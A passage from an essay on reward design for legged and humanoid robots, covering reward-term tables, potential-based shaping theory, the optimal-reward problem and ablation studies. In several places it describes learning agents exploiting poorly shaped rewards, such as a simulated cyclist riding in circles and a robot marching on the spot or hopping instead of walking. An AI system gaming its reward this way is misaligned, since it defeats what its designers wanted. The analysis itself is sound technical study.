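Bohlinger and Peters give points only for outcomes and use posture terms only to subtract points, whereas Yu and colleagues also give points for a level torso, low tilting speed and the right height. Before penalties, a robot that ignores a command to walk at 1 metre per second and stands upright, facing the right way, would earn about 37 per cent of the maximum under Bohlinger and Peters' reward at full curriculum. It would earn about 63 per cent under the locomotion part of Yu and colleagues' reward. Walking still scores higher under both, but the robot has less to gain from obeying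 the command under Yu and colleagues' reward.

### How step terms choose between gaits

Both long lists contain a term for the time a foot spends in the air, with a reference of 0.4 seconds. Yu and colleagues penalize swings longer than this, while Bohlinger and Peters scale the reference to the robot's size and penalize swings shorter than the scaled value.

Suppose two gaits score the same on every term except the one for swing time, and one has swings of 0.3 seconds while the other has swings of 0.5. Yu and colleagues subtract 2.0 points when the foot lands for each second of swing beyond 0.4, so the slower-stepping gait loses 0.2 points at every landing and the quicker one loses nothing. Under Bohlinger and Peters' term, the slower-stepping gait scores higher on a robot for which the reference stays at 0.4 seconds. A command to walk at a certain speed favours neither gait, so the preference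 comes from the designer, as the argument from designed reflexes requires.

The preference is weak, however. If the slow-stepping robot lands a foot every half second and receives 50 scores a second, the loss of 0.2 is spread over 25 scores, or 0.008 each. A robot that is always about 0.045 metres per second off the commanded speed loses the same amount under this reward. Slow steps would therefore score higher again if they helped the robot hold its speed even slightly better.

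Another of Bohlinger and Peters' terms can have a stronger effect, changing which gait scores higher. It subtracts 1 point whenever the left and right feet of a pair are both off the ground. Suppose a two-legged robot can either hop at exactly the commanded speed, with both feet in the air half the time, or walk 0.2 metres per second too slowly. If the remaining terms are equal, hopping scores 0.30 points higher without this term. With the term at full weight, hopping loses 0.5 points on average, so walking scores 0.20 points higher.

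Even so, the 23 terms leave much of a gait unspecified. Bohlinger and Peters apply them to 15 quadrupeds, 31 bipeds and humanoids, and 4 hexapods, with automatic adjustments for properties such as size, mass and number of joints. Because the same terms are used for both six-legged robots and humanoids, they cannot specify when each knee should bend. In contrast, Brooks's wiring for Allen determined which command reached the motors at every moment.

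### Effects and tuning that a table does not record

A reward table shows what engineers asked for, but not whether any particular term had an effect. The penalty for passing a joint limit might be zero throughout most of training if another term already keeps the joints near their default angles. Two terms may also encourage nearly the same behavior. For example, Bohlinger and Peters penalize both changes in the action from one step to the next and changes in those changes. A robot that moves smoothly enough to avoid one penalty will avoid much of the other. To find out what a term does, someone has to train the robot again without it.

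A well-planned list does not guarantee the behaviour either. Orsula and colleagues tried three standard learning algorithms on their tasks, and none solved the assembly of a solar panel or the capture of tumbling debris by a spacecraft with an arm. The cause may be the algorithms or the rewards, but in either case an engineer's description of the steps towards a result was not enough to produce it, which is a difficulty for the argument's third premise.

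The printed weights are also final values, so a reader can't tell from them how many other values the designers tried, or which terms they added after watching a robot move badly. Papers occasionally include traces of this work. For example, Yu and colleagues note that their foothold formula can wrongly count a slope as missing support, so on continuous slopes they give the full foothold score wherever the robot steps.

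Unreported tuning matters to the comparison with Brooks's layers. Engineers have more control over the result than the table suggests if they adjust the weights until the robot walks as desired, and less if they copy the list unchanged from an earlier robot. Bohlinger and Peters took their walking task from earlier work on networks that control many kinds of robot, and a reader cannot tell from the weights how much they were adjusted along the way.

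### What engineers fix outside the reward

The trained network does not drive the motors directly. In *Shape Your Body*, it chooses a target angle for each joint:

target angle = default angle + scale × action

A hand-written controller then pushes the joint towards the target, harder when the gap is larger, and damps its motion. This is proportional-derivative (PD) control, and engineers set its two gains, one for the strength of the push and one for the damping. If the network outputs zero for every joint, the controllers pull the robot into its default pose. On Duke Humanoid V2, the network runs 50 times a second and the joint controllers 200 times, so the controllers keep responding between network outputs.

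These controllers are designed reflexes in the full sense, because each responds to a joint's angle and speed by a fixed rule whose form an engineer chose. Unlike the reward terms, they remain in the finished robot. They are the closest thing in a modern walking robot to Brooks's bottom layer, although the network acts by changing their targets, whereas Brooks's upper layers replaced the lower layers' commands.

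Bohlinger and Peters found that such settings can matter a lot. After training, they froze the network and searched in simulation for better robot designs, starting from randomly altered versions of existing robots. For the MIT Humanoid, the search changed the default joint angles and the gains most, and also made the feet smaller. Copying only the improved gains into the starting design raised the average return from 5.8 to 12.5, with the same network and reward terms. The random alterations had left plenty of room for improvement, so the return would probably rise less for a well-designed robot.

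A termination rule can enforce a requirement early in training that the reward enforces later. At the start of Bohlinger and Peters' training, an episode ends when the robot's body sinks below 80 per cent of its normal standing height, and the penalty for being too low has no weight. As the curriculum coefficient rises, the height limit falls to zero and the penalty grows to full strength. Yu and colleagues use termination to prevent a shortcut. When the robot must cross a gap, the episode ends if a foot drops too far below the ground, so climbing down into the gap does not count as crossing it.

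An episode can also end without a penalty. In the writing task, after a short grace period, Li and colleagues stop an episode if the wrist strays more than half a metre from the line. They then credit the robot with the critic's estimate of the reward it would still have earned. This saves simulation time on hopeless attempts without the loss of future reward that usually follows a fall.

Terrain schedules determine which situations the robot meets and in what order. Yu and colleagues use five kinds of terrain with 20 levels of difficulty each. Gaps widen from 10 to 80 centimetres, and platforms rise from 5 to 40. The skills the robot learned from this schedule extended beyond the training range. The real robot crossed a 90-centimetre gap in 17 of 20 trials and climbed a 45-centimetre platform in 19 of 20.

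Symmetry can also come from outside the reward. Yu and colleagues list no reward term for it, but they train on each stretch of simulated walking together with a copy that swaps left and right. They also build part of the network so that mirrored inputs produce mirrored internal signals. When they trained without either measure, the robot drifted, turned unevenly and always led with the same leg. With both measures, it could lead with either leg.

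Li and colleagues' staged training resembles Brooks's layering because each new task gets its own small corrector on top of the frozen network. The corrector initially changes almost nothing, so the robot starts with its existing abilities. Before this extra training, the robot never completed the writing task, and afterwards it succeeded in about 98 per cent of trials. The engineers chose the stages and what to freeze, but training produced both the frozen network and the correctors.

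Brooks pointed out in 2025 that people still specify the "ends" of end-to-end learning. This applies more directly to the design of a system's inputs and outputs than to its reward terms. Yu and colleagues call their method end-to-end because one network takes in camera images and body readings and outputs joint targets. But they first crop and shrink each image from 640 × 360 pixels to 36 × 36, and hand-written controllers turn the joint targets into torque. Brooks's point applies to both of these steps, but we cannot infer from it whether the network between them responds by reflex or chooses actions by their consequences.

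## What theory says a reward term fixes

A reward table lists what engineers scored but not what behaviour the scoring produces, which is the subject of the argument's third premise. Theory can settle part of this question exactly, by working out which behaviour would earn the highest return under a given reward function. It treats the robot and its surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, with states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward for each move and a discount factor. The *optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected return. If adding a term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, the term specifies nothing about the best way to behave, however detailed its formula.

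### Bonuses that cancel out

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to a short row of states in which every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move in the right direction earns 3 extra points, a move forward and a move back together earn 1 point. Without discounting, an agent that repeats these two moves forever eventually collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

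The slides present a paper of the same name. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known faults of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form. To build a bonus that has it, the engineer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

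F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains points by moving to a state of higher potential and pays them back by returning. Over three moves, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, set the potential to zero in any state that ends an episode. The total is then −Φ₀, whatever the robot did during the episode. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

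*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling may make a worse policy optimal, unless the engineer knows more about the environment.

The difference shows in a robot with three states: both feet on the ground, one foot raised, and step completed, which ends the episode. From the first state it can raise a foot. From the second it can complete the step, for 1 point, or put the foot back where it was. With a discount factor of 0.9, raising the foot and stepping earns 0.9 points. If an engineer adds an ordinary bonus of 0.3 points each time the robot raises a foot, stepping straight away earns 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 points. Repeatedly raising the foot and putting it back, forever, earns 0.3 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.3/0.19, or about 1.58 points.

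To put the bonus in the harmless form, the engineer gives the raised-foot state a potential of 0.3 and the other two states a potential of zero. Raising the foot then earns 0.27, and lowering it either way subtracts 0.3.

| | No bonus | Ordinary bonus of 0.3 | Potential of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward straight away | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| March on the spot forever | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |

An ordinary bonus may be too small to cause this problem, since marching on the spot gives the highest return here only if the bonus exceeds about 0.21 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, that threshold falls to about 0.02 points, because many more repetitions count towards the return.

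### Which robot terms have this form

Very few reward terms in robot learning are potential-based. Jeon, Heim and colleagues noted in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) that most successful robot learning had used direct rewards, which score the current state or action rather than the change in potential. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues also describe direct terms for walking in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), including foot height, upright posture and distance from a default pose.

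Progress terms come closest to being changes in potential. Matarić's homing term was one, apart from the discount factor, if the reward for moving towards home equalled the penalty for moving the same distance away. But the term switched off when the robot dropped its puck, so the robot could still collect reward from it by making repeated deliveries, which was its task.

A penalty on changes in the joint commands subtracts points when the command changes and again when it changes back. These penalties do not cancel, even though the term may look like a difference between two states.

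A constant bonus for staying upright affects which policy is best only because a fall ends the episode. If episodes never ended, every policy would collect the same bonus. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.05 points per step adds up to 5 points over an endless walk, so an engineer would have to give the robot 5 points when it fell to cancel the bonus's effect. Engineers don't want to do that, because the bonus is meant to favour staying upright.

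Posture terms show most clearly that a reward term in the harmless potential form adds no net reward for the behavior it targets. Suppose a term gives 2 points when the robot's body is at the desired height and nothing when it crouches. As a direct reward, standing earns 2 points at every step, or 200 points of return at a discount factor of 0.99. In potential form, a robot that rises from a crouch earns 1.98 points once, then loses 0.02 at every step it stays up. After discounting, those losses total 1.98 and cancel the gain from standing up.

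Jeon and colleagues trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run, using reward terms for orientation, body height and joint positions in either direct or potential form. The desired height was 0.60 metres, and the body averaged 0.596 metres with direct terms and 0.639 with potential terms. This is what the theory would predict, although the potential terms did not have the exact form it requires. The full discounted formula made learning unstable, so they left γ out of the bonus and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Because they still discounted the return, the terms do not cancel completely, and what remains is equal to the direct reward at a hundredth of its weight.

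The theorem supports the argument about designed reflexes more than it weakens it. A foot-height term in potential form could help a robot learn more quickly to lift its feet, but the optimal policy would lift them no higher than the task and the other terms made worthwhile. Engineers who want high steps for their own sake need a term that rewards foot height directly. The usual shaping terms are not in potential form, so they are part of what the robot is trained to maximize and can specify how it moves.

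*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the classical guarantee for a potential that stays fixed. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) reports that the guarantee also holds for potentials that change during training, and credits the proof to Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko. The extension doesn't cover a curriculum like Bohlinger and Peters', which raises the weight of direct penalties.

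Rewards written by language models don't automatically have the guarantee either. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that it does not claim the guarantee for its generated rewards, and notes that even a bonus given only once can change which course of action scores best.

### The optimal policy and the learned one

These guarantees concern the optimal policy, which training may never reach. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a small grid through a single gap in a line of lava, where touching the lava ended the episode. One shaping potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. Both leave the optimal policy practically unchanged (a time limit makes the guarantee slightly inexact), but only the shortest-path potential sped up learning compared with no shaping.

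The straight-line potential also more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training. The potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and it also had to be 0 in lava because lava ends the episode. Halfway across, a step into the lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best ordinary step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent ends in lava or at the goal, so lava is never the best choice. But an agent whose moves are still close to random hasn't learned that yet. As a control, Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave agents a bonus for progress with no matching penalty for going back, and in 20 runs none of them learned the task.

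OBELIX used a kind of learner that stores an estimate of future reward for each action. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping bonus or starts with its estimates raised by the potential. In effect, the potential is the designer's first guess at future reward, which experience then corrects.

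### The best reward for a limited learner

If training stops short of the optimal policy, an accurate description of what the designer wants may not be the most useful reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two. *Fitness* is the measure by which the designer judges the trained agent, and the reward is whatever the agent learns from. Choosing a reward then becomes a search problem:

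R* = arg max over R of E[F(A(R))]

Here A(R) is what learner A does when it learns from reward R, F measures the fitness of that behavior (F stood for the shaping bonus above), and E is the average over the environments the learner might meet. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of a robot hand whose reward might combine closeness to an object, contact and the object's height, while the designer cares only how reliably the hand picks things up.

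A learner that always found the optimal policy, with a return that matched fitness, could do no better than to receive fitness itself as its reward. Singh and colleagues showed what happens to a learner that falls short of this. Their simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one gave the highest fitness:

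| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. It penalizes thirst by 0.04 points, although thirst does not directly affect fitness. Every reward that beat the best reward based only on fitness penalized thirst, and fitness fell quickly when the penalty was larger or smaller. With a heavy penalty, the animal drank so much that it seldom ate.

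The thirst penalty helps because it arrives sooner than the reward for eating. An animal rewarded only for eating is slow to learn that a trip to the water will let it eat again many steps later. Negative rewards may also help by encouraging exploration. Singh and colleagues suggest that a reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise did very badly because it never makes a familiar action look worse than an untried one, so the animal explores too little.

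In a second experiment, the boxes held no food until halfway through the animal's life. The best of 54,000 rewards favoured half-open boxes. Animals that learned from this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and could feed as soon as food appeared.

Someone who read that reward as a specification would conclude that the designer wanted boxes opened, which is a problem for the argument's first premise. Engineers may penalize bent knees because they want straight legs, or because their algorithm doesn't find a stable walk in the available time without the penalty, and the formula is the same in both cases. The best reward also depends on the learner, so a better algorithm could make a term unnecessary even if the engineers still want the same things. Brooks's levels of competence were different because each described behaviour he wanted to see.

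The reward also left the animals a good deal to learn. It was the same for all of them, but each had to find out where its own food and water were.

### Every policy maximizes something

A defender of the goal-maximizer view might point out that training pushes a policy towards maximum return, and conclude that the result is a maximizer. But just as an automatic door can be said to maximize something, any policy at all maximizes the return of some reward function. Take a policy π that performs the action π(s) in state s, and define

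R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

The policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, and no policy can earn more. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

A policy doesn't determine a unique reward either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends Ng and colleagues' theorem to every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies. These changes include doubling every reward and adding a potential-based term, so an observer who sees only optimal behaviour can't recover the reward behind it.

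The claim that a policy maximizes a reward is informative only if someone could write down that reward without first knowing the policy, and if the reward predicts behaviour in new conditions. For example, a robot that maximizes a reward for reaching a doorway should look for another route when someone blocks the corridor. The reward constructed from π predicts only that the robot will do whatever π does.

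Although that reward is a constructed example, an engineer could really train with one like it. Suppose the engineer has a prescribed command a*(s) for every state and scores the robot by −(a − a*(s))². The robot gets the highest possible score, zero, by issuing the prescribed command each time, regardless of where that command leads or what the discount factor is. Reinforcement learning then amounts to copying, and the third premise holds fully, because perfect training would reproduce the designer's own table of responses.

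Walking rewards differ considerably from this. A penalty on bent joints compares the robot with a single default pose, whatever its sensors read. The motion-copying rewards of Li and colleagues give a target for each moment, but they score where the body ends up, so the robot still has to find joint commands that bring it there without a fall. A penalty on changes in the command does score an action against a prescribed one, the previous action. By itself it would favour a robot that never changed its command, so it only works alongside other terms. Li and colleagues did train part of their network to copy the commands of an existing controller, but that stage needs no reward function.

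### How many seconds count

The discount factor γ limits how far into the future rewards can be and still add much to the return. If every step earns a reward of 1, the return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). This is a rough horizon in steps, and dividing it by the number of actions per second gives the horizon in seconds.

| Discount factor | Horizon in steps | At 50 actions a second | At 100 actions a second |
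|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.67 seconds | 0.33 seconds |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 seconds | 1 second |

About 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the horizon, but the weight soon becomes negligible. Seo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97 for walking at a commanded speed and 0.99 for copying whole-body motion. They gave the walking robot a new command every ten seconds. At 50 actions a second, a discount factor of 0.97 gives a reward ten seconds away about a four-millionth of the weight of an immediate one, so the return includes practically no reward for getting into a good position for the next command. The lower discount factor also reduces the loss from falling. A robot that earns one point per step loses about 33 points of return when it falls, compared with 100 at 0.99.

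So it makes little sense to say that a policy trained this way has the goal of reaching the far end of a building. If it gets there, an operator or a planner has been sending it suitable commands. The policy could still have goals on the scale of a step or two. When someone shoves a robot, it has to put a foot in the right place within about half a second, which is inside the horizon. It might do so by a fixed response or by comparing where different footholds would lead, and we can't tell which from the discount factor.

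A designer can also do the looking ahead in the learner's place. Klassen discusses the potential Φ = V*, where V*(s) is the highest return obtainable from state s. The reward for each move, including the bonus, is then

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

This is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so a learner that considers only the next reward will choose correctly. Laud (2004) describes the aim of shaping similarly in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. He defines the *reward horizon* as the delay between an action and an accurate estimate of its value, and shows that the right bonus can cut it to one step without changing the optimal policy. As a practical example, Jeon and colleagues mention that Tyler Westenbroek and others used a value function from simulation to teach a cart to balance a pole with a discount factor of zero.

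Anyone who knew V* exactly would already have solved the problem, so engineers have to use approximations. Even so, the result complicates both sides of the dispute. The designer supplies the foresight, as the argument for reflexes holds, and the learner only has to acquire a response to each state. But those responses are optimal for a distant outcome, which is all the original reward described.

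### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximizing even a simple reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, memory and language. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, for instance, would have to learn to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and remember where they go. On this view, long lists of gait reward terms look like a temporary aid for weak learners. That fits well with the reward design problem, which Singh helped formulate in 2009.

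The proposal builds on what Sutton called the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. This is stronger than the trivial claim that every policy maximizes something, because it requires that every goal have a reward that captures it.

*Reward is not enough* (2022) replies using the same kitchen example. Someone has to make sure the robot doesn't harm a new pet or a toddler to keep the kitchen clean. One can add constraints to the reward or to the kitchen, but an intelligent human has to supply them and check them again whenever the household changes. This is a good objection to the idea that a designer can write one short reward and do nothing more. But as with the car's navigation system, the fact that humans designed the robot doesn't settle whether it chooses actions by their consequences.

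The reward hypothesis has limits. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) shows that for some tasks, no standard reward function, which depends only on the current state and action, can express what is wanted. For example, suppose a robot takes two steps and must use a different foot for each, but may start with either. Left-right and right-left are both acceptable, while left-left and right-right are hops. Let the reward depend only on which step it is and which foot the robot uses. If the two acceptable sequences both earn the highest return M, they earn 2M together. The two hops contain the same four rewards, so they also earn 2M together. Neither hop can exceed M, so each earns exactly M, and the reward doesn't distinguish walking from hopping.

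This case is easy to fix. If the state records which foot landed last, the engineer can give a point for using the other one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) provides a more general solution by proving that several separate scores can characterize any set of deterministic policies. Here, one could count left and right steps separately and require a minimum of each. The restriction therefore comes partly from adding everything into one number, which Brooks's layers did not do.

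*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a limit that matters more for trained robots. In its example, two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward function can make one score higher than the other, because the return depends only on what happens along the way. Similarly, if a blocked path never occurs in a walking robot's simulator, a policy that would try another route and one that would keep walking into the obstacle earn the same return in training, whatever reward terms the engineers have written.

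## Experiments that remove, add or replace reward terms

If reward terms work like OBELIX's layers, a robot retrained without one term should lose the behaviour that the term names and keep the rest. This experiment, called an *ablation*, tests whether designers set a behaviour through a particular term. It doesn't test whether the trained robot acts on reflex, because a robot that chose its actions by their consequences could also lose a gait when its reward changed.

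### A humanoid that hopped

Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) instead started with a few reward terms and added more in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*. They wanted the humanoid robot Digit to stand and walk on command, with as few restrictions on its movement as possible. Their first terms scored only speed, heading and an upright torso. The robot trained on these terms followed the commands by jumping with both feet instead of walking.

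Five different changes each turned the hop into a walk. Four altered the reward, by adding a term for body height, a term tied to a clock that times the steps, a term for changes in foot contact, or a term for having only one foot on the ground. The fifth adjusted the amount of random variation in the actions the robot tried during training. Van Marum and colleagues chose the one-foot term because it was the most reliable, restricted the robot least and needed no tuning. They then added terms for style and for easier transfer to the real robot:

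| Term | Weight | What scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | 0.15 each | Matching the command |
| Heading | 0.1 | Matching the command |
| Roll and pitch | 0.2 | An upright torso |
| Foot contact | 0.1 | One foot alone on the ground at some moment in the last 0.2 seconds |
| Body height | 0.05 | A constant height |
| Foot air time | 1.0, only at landings | Long swings; those under 0.4 seconds lose points |
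| Foot orientation | 0.05 | Feet pointing straight ahead |
| Foot position | 0.05 | A set stance, scored only when the command is to stand |
| Arm position | 0.03 | Arms near set angles |
| Body acceleration | 0.1 | Smooth movement |
| Change of action | 0.02 | Small changes between steps |
| Torque | 0.02 | Low torque |

A robot that hops with its feet together loses the 0.1 points for foot contact at every step. It would lose the same amount on the forward-speed term if it were 0.47 metres per second off the commanded speed. But the contact term doesn't fully describe walking, because a fast hop with slightly staggered landings and take-offs could also receive those points.

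The other four changes also produced walking, so walking didn't depend on this term the way pushing depended on OBELIX's pusher. One of those changes, adjusting the random variation, didn't alter the score of any finished gait, so the hopping must have depended partly on how the algorithm searched. Van Marum and colleagues raised a similar doubt about their style terms. Without the air-time term, for example, the robot stepped too often, but they couldn't tell whether the algorithm had failed to find the best behaviour under the shorter reward or the shorter reward was inadequate. The term helps a limited learner if the algorithm failed, like the thirst penalty that Singh and colleagues found, but adds a preference that the other terms don't express if the shorter reward was inadequate.

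Van Marum and colleagues left out a term that rewards keeping two feet on the ground while standing, because it would penalize the steps a robot needs to recover from a push. When the command is to stand, the contact term gives full points wherever the feet are, and the robot stands still because most of the other terms score higher when it does. But two details of the reward table do favour standing, since the foot-position term applies only when the command is to stand, and the speed term becomes stricter. A drift of 0.1 metres per second earns 95 per cent of the speed points during a walk, but only 61 per cent when the robot should be standing.

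Two policies trained with the same reward function also differed in how easily the robot fell over. In tests on a real Digit robot, a weight on a rope pulled the robot with a set force for a set time while it stood. The first policy failed completely at the strongest backward pull. Its training had included shoves of up to 800 newtons, but each lasted only a fiftieth of a second, so they delivered an impulse of at most 16 newton-seconds, compared with 107 in the hardest of these tests. Van Marum and colleagues then trained a new policy with the same reward, but used gentler shoves lasting up to half a second and let each command last longer. The new policy passed every test, including later ones at 129 newton-seconds.

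### Leaving out one term at a time

More systematic ablations appeared in 2026. *SKATER* (2026) describes a humanoid on roller skates that learns the swizzle, a movement in which a skater pushes both feet out and draws them in again without lifting either. Two of its terms concern the zero moment point, a point on the ground that stays inside the area spanned by the feet as long as the robot isn't tipping over. The results come from five random seeds for each reward function:

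| Term left out | How the robot then moves | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the feet | The shape of the swizzle breaks down | Feet outside the allowed distance 76 per cent of the time |
| Wheels sliding along their axles | It lifts its feet, as in stepping | Sliding rises from 0.19 to 2.54; highest energy use |
| Zero moment point | It lifts its feet, as in stepping | Survival on the hardest command falls from 65 to 26 per cent |
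| Margin for the zero moment point | It still swizzles | Survival on the hardest command falls to zero |
| Symmetry | It shuffles with its feet low | Highest survival in ordinary conditions; worse turning and energy use |

The terms for foot distance and sliding act somewhat like layers, since removing either one makes the thing it is named for much worse. But no single term accounts for the swizzle. Four of the five removals destroy it, and removing the symmetry term produces a different movement rather than a lopsided swizzle.

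A few other removals have the narrow effect that the layer analogy predicts. The reward for *X2-N* (2026), a humanoid with wheels on its legs, includes a term that compensates for centrifugal force. Without it, the robot's body rolled more in turns and the robot followed its path less accurately, especially at high speed. In *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), a humanoid copies martial arts movements and gets up after falls. Without the reward for body height, which is close to a description of getting up, it no longer recovered from falls, but it still copied part of the test motion, lasting 300 to 400 of 500 steps.

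Getting up depended on more than that term. Leaving out the term for body orientation made the whole training run collapse after about 5,000 iterations. When episodes started with the robot on the ground and the termination rule allowed no time for recovery, each one ended after a single step. A grace period of three seconds kept the robot in the episode for about that long, but by itself didn't get it to stand up.

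Removing reward terms sometimes changes how a robot moves without preventing it from achieving the outcome. *Physics-Guided Biomechanical Gait Adaptation for Humanoid Locomotion on Extreme Sloped Terrains* (2026) describes training in two stages, the first mainly for balance and the second with added posture and gait terms. After the first stage alone, the robot completed every test on a 20-degree slope, though slowly and in a crouch. The posture and gait terms therefore account for the upright walk but not the ability to cross the slope. However, when engineers removed these terms and the related critic information from the second stage, the robot failed completely, a worse result than after the first stage alone. They removed the posture and gait terms as a group, so the effect of each is unknown.

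In *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026), a humanoid balances on one leg, and no single removal stopped it from doing so. With every term in place it succeeded in 98.9 per cent of tests. Leaving out a reward for a safe margin of balance, measured in time, reduced this to 73.3 per cent, and four other terms were worth between 12 and 17 percentage points each. Taking away an input did more damage than removing any of these terms. Without information about its capture point, roughly the spot where it would need support to come to rest, the robot succeeded in only 55.6 per cent of tests. *PRIOR* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a humanoid that walks over obstacles. Its average reward fell further without terrain estimation than without a term for how the feet land. (Average reward is a poor measure of the landing term, because a function with fewer positive terms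 may simply offer fewer points.)

Removing a reward term can also change behaviour that the term doesn't directly reward. *Fingers as Legs* (2026) describes a robot hand that walks on its fingers, trained with twelve random seeds for each reward function. Without the direction objective, the measure of how often all five fingers took part was 0.31 higher (uncertainty range 0.07 to 0.52).

With other reward functions, robots learn almost nothing once engineers remove some of the terms. In *MAPL* (2026), the reward for a legged robot comes from ranked pairs of movements. The robot didn't learn usable walking from rankings by speed alone, and it did best when rankings by stability and smoothness were included too. Digit had learned to hop with only its first reward terms, although these included one for an upright torso. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning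 for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) reports that a humanoid never learned to get off the floor when engineers removed the balance terms, the critic's balance information and the curriculum. They removed all three together, so the failure can't be attributed to the missing reward terms alone.

These ablations probably overstate how much a robot needs each term. Engineers choose weights that work well together, so removing one term leaves the others badly matched. In *Fingers as Legs*, for example, the weights came from earlier work on the real hand and stayed the same throughout the ablation. Before publishing, engineers presumably also drop terms that have no effect, so most of the terms left to test are helpful.

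### Walking with fewer than ten terms

In December 2025, Seo and colleagues cut most of the reward terms at once, using fewer than 10 and noting that rewards for humanoids often have 20 or more. Their policies learned to walk in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The same short list of terms worked for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, and with three learning algorithms, FastSAC, FastTD3 and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO was slower, though, and struggled when the robot was shoved every one to three seconds.

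Because the list works with all three algorithms, its terms are unlikely to only correct a weakness in one of them. But Seo and colleagues mainly varied the algorithm and its settings, and tried to keep the reward nearly identical. Their results therefore show that a short list is enough, but not which of the usual 20 terms had no effect.

They also made many choices by hand, both inside and outside the reward:

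| What the engineers wanted | How they specified it |
|---|---|
| Feet that lift clear of the ground | A reward term for foot height |
| An ordinary stance | Penalties on leaving a default pose, turning the feet out of parallel or crossing them |
| An upright body that doesn't fall | A torso penalty, a bonus for each step survived, and an end to the episode if anything but a foot touches the ground |
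| An even gait | Mirrored training data, with no reward term |
| Smooth control | A penalty on changes of action |
| Easier early learning | A curriculum that raises the penalties as episodes get longer |
| Standing still | A speed command of zero in 20 per cent of cases |
| Balance on rough ground and after shoves | Mixed terrain and random pushes |

Some of the design has therefore only moved from the reward to other parts of training. Symmetry comes from the training data, and the robot learns to stand because it often receives a command to stop. But the terms for swing time, foot slip and torque that appear in many longer lists of reward terms have no direct replacement here. The robots walk without them, so engineers don't need to specify all those details to get a working gait. They may still want the terms to get a particular style, which Seo and colleagues were not trying to enforce.

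### Gaits that no term describes

Four years earlier, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, had trained a four-legged Unitree A1 with a reward in three parts:

r = −20|v − v*| − (sideways speed)² − (turning speed)² − 0.04 × power + 20v*

The reward terms up to and including turning speed score how well the robot moves in a straight line at the target speed v*. Power is the sum over the motors of torque times joint speed, and the last term is a bonus for staying up. A robot that stands still loses 20v* for missing the target speed and gains 20v* for staying up, so it scores zero. During training, the robot learned to stand still before it learned to walk.

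Fu and colleagues trained separate policies for three speeds. At 0.375 metres per second the robot walked, moving one foot at a time. At 0.9 it trotted, moving diagonal legs together, and at 1.5 it bounced, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The same patterns appeared on the real robot. The reward has no term for the feet or the order in which they land. The gaits arose because each uses less energy than the others at its own speed.

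Without the energy term, all the policies tapped their feet rapidly, so removing it eliminates three gaits that it doesn't specify. The energy term also replaces several terms that engineers usually write separately. Torque, foot slip, joint speed and changes of action all fell during training, although the reward penalized none of them directly.

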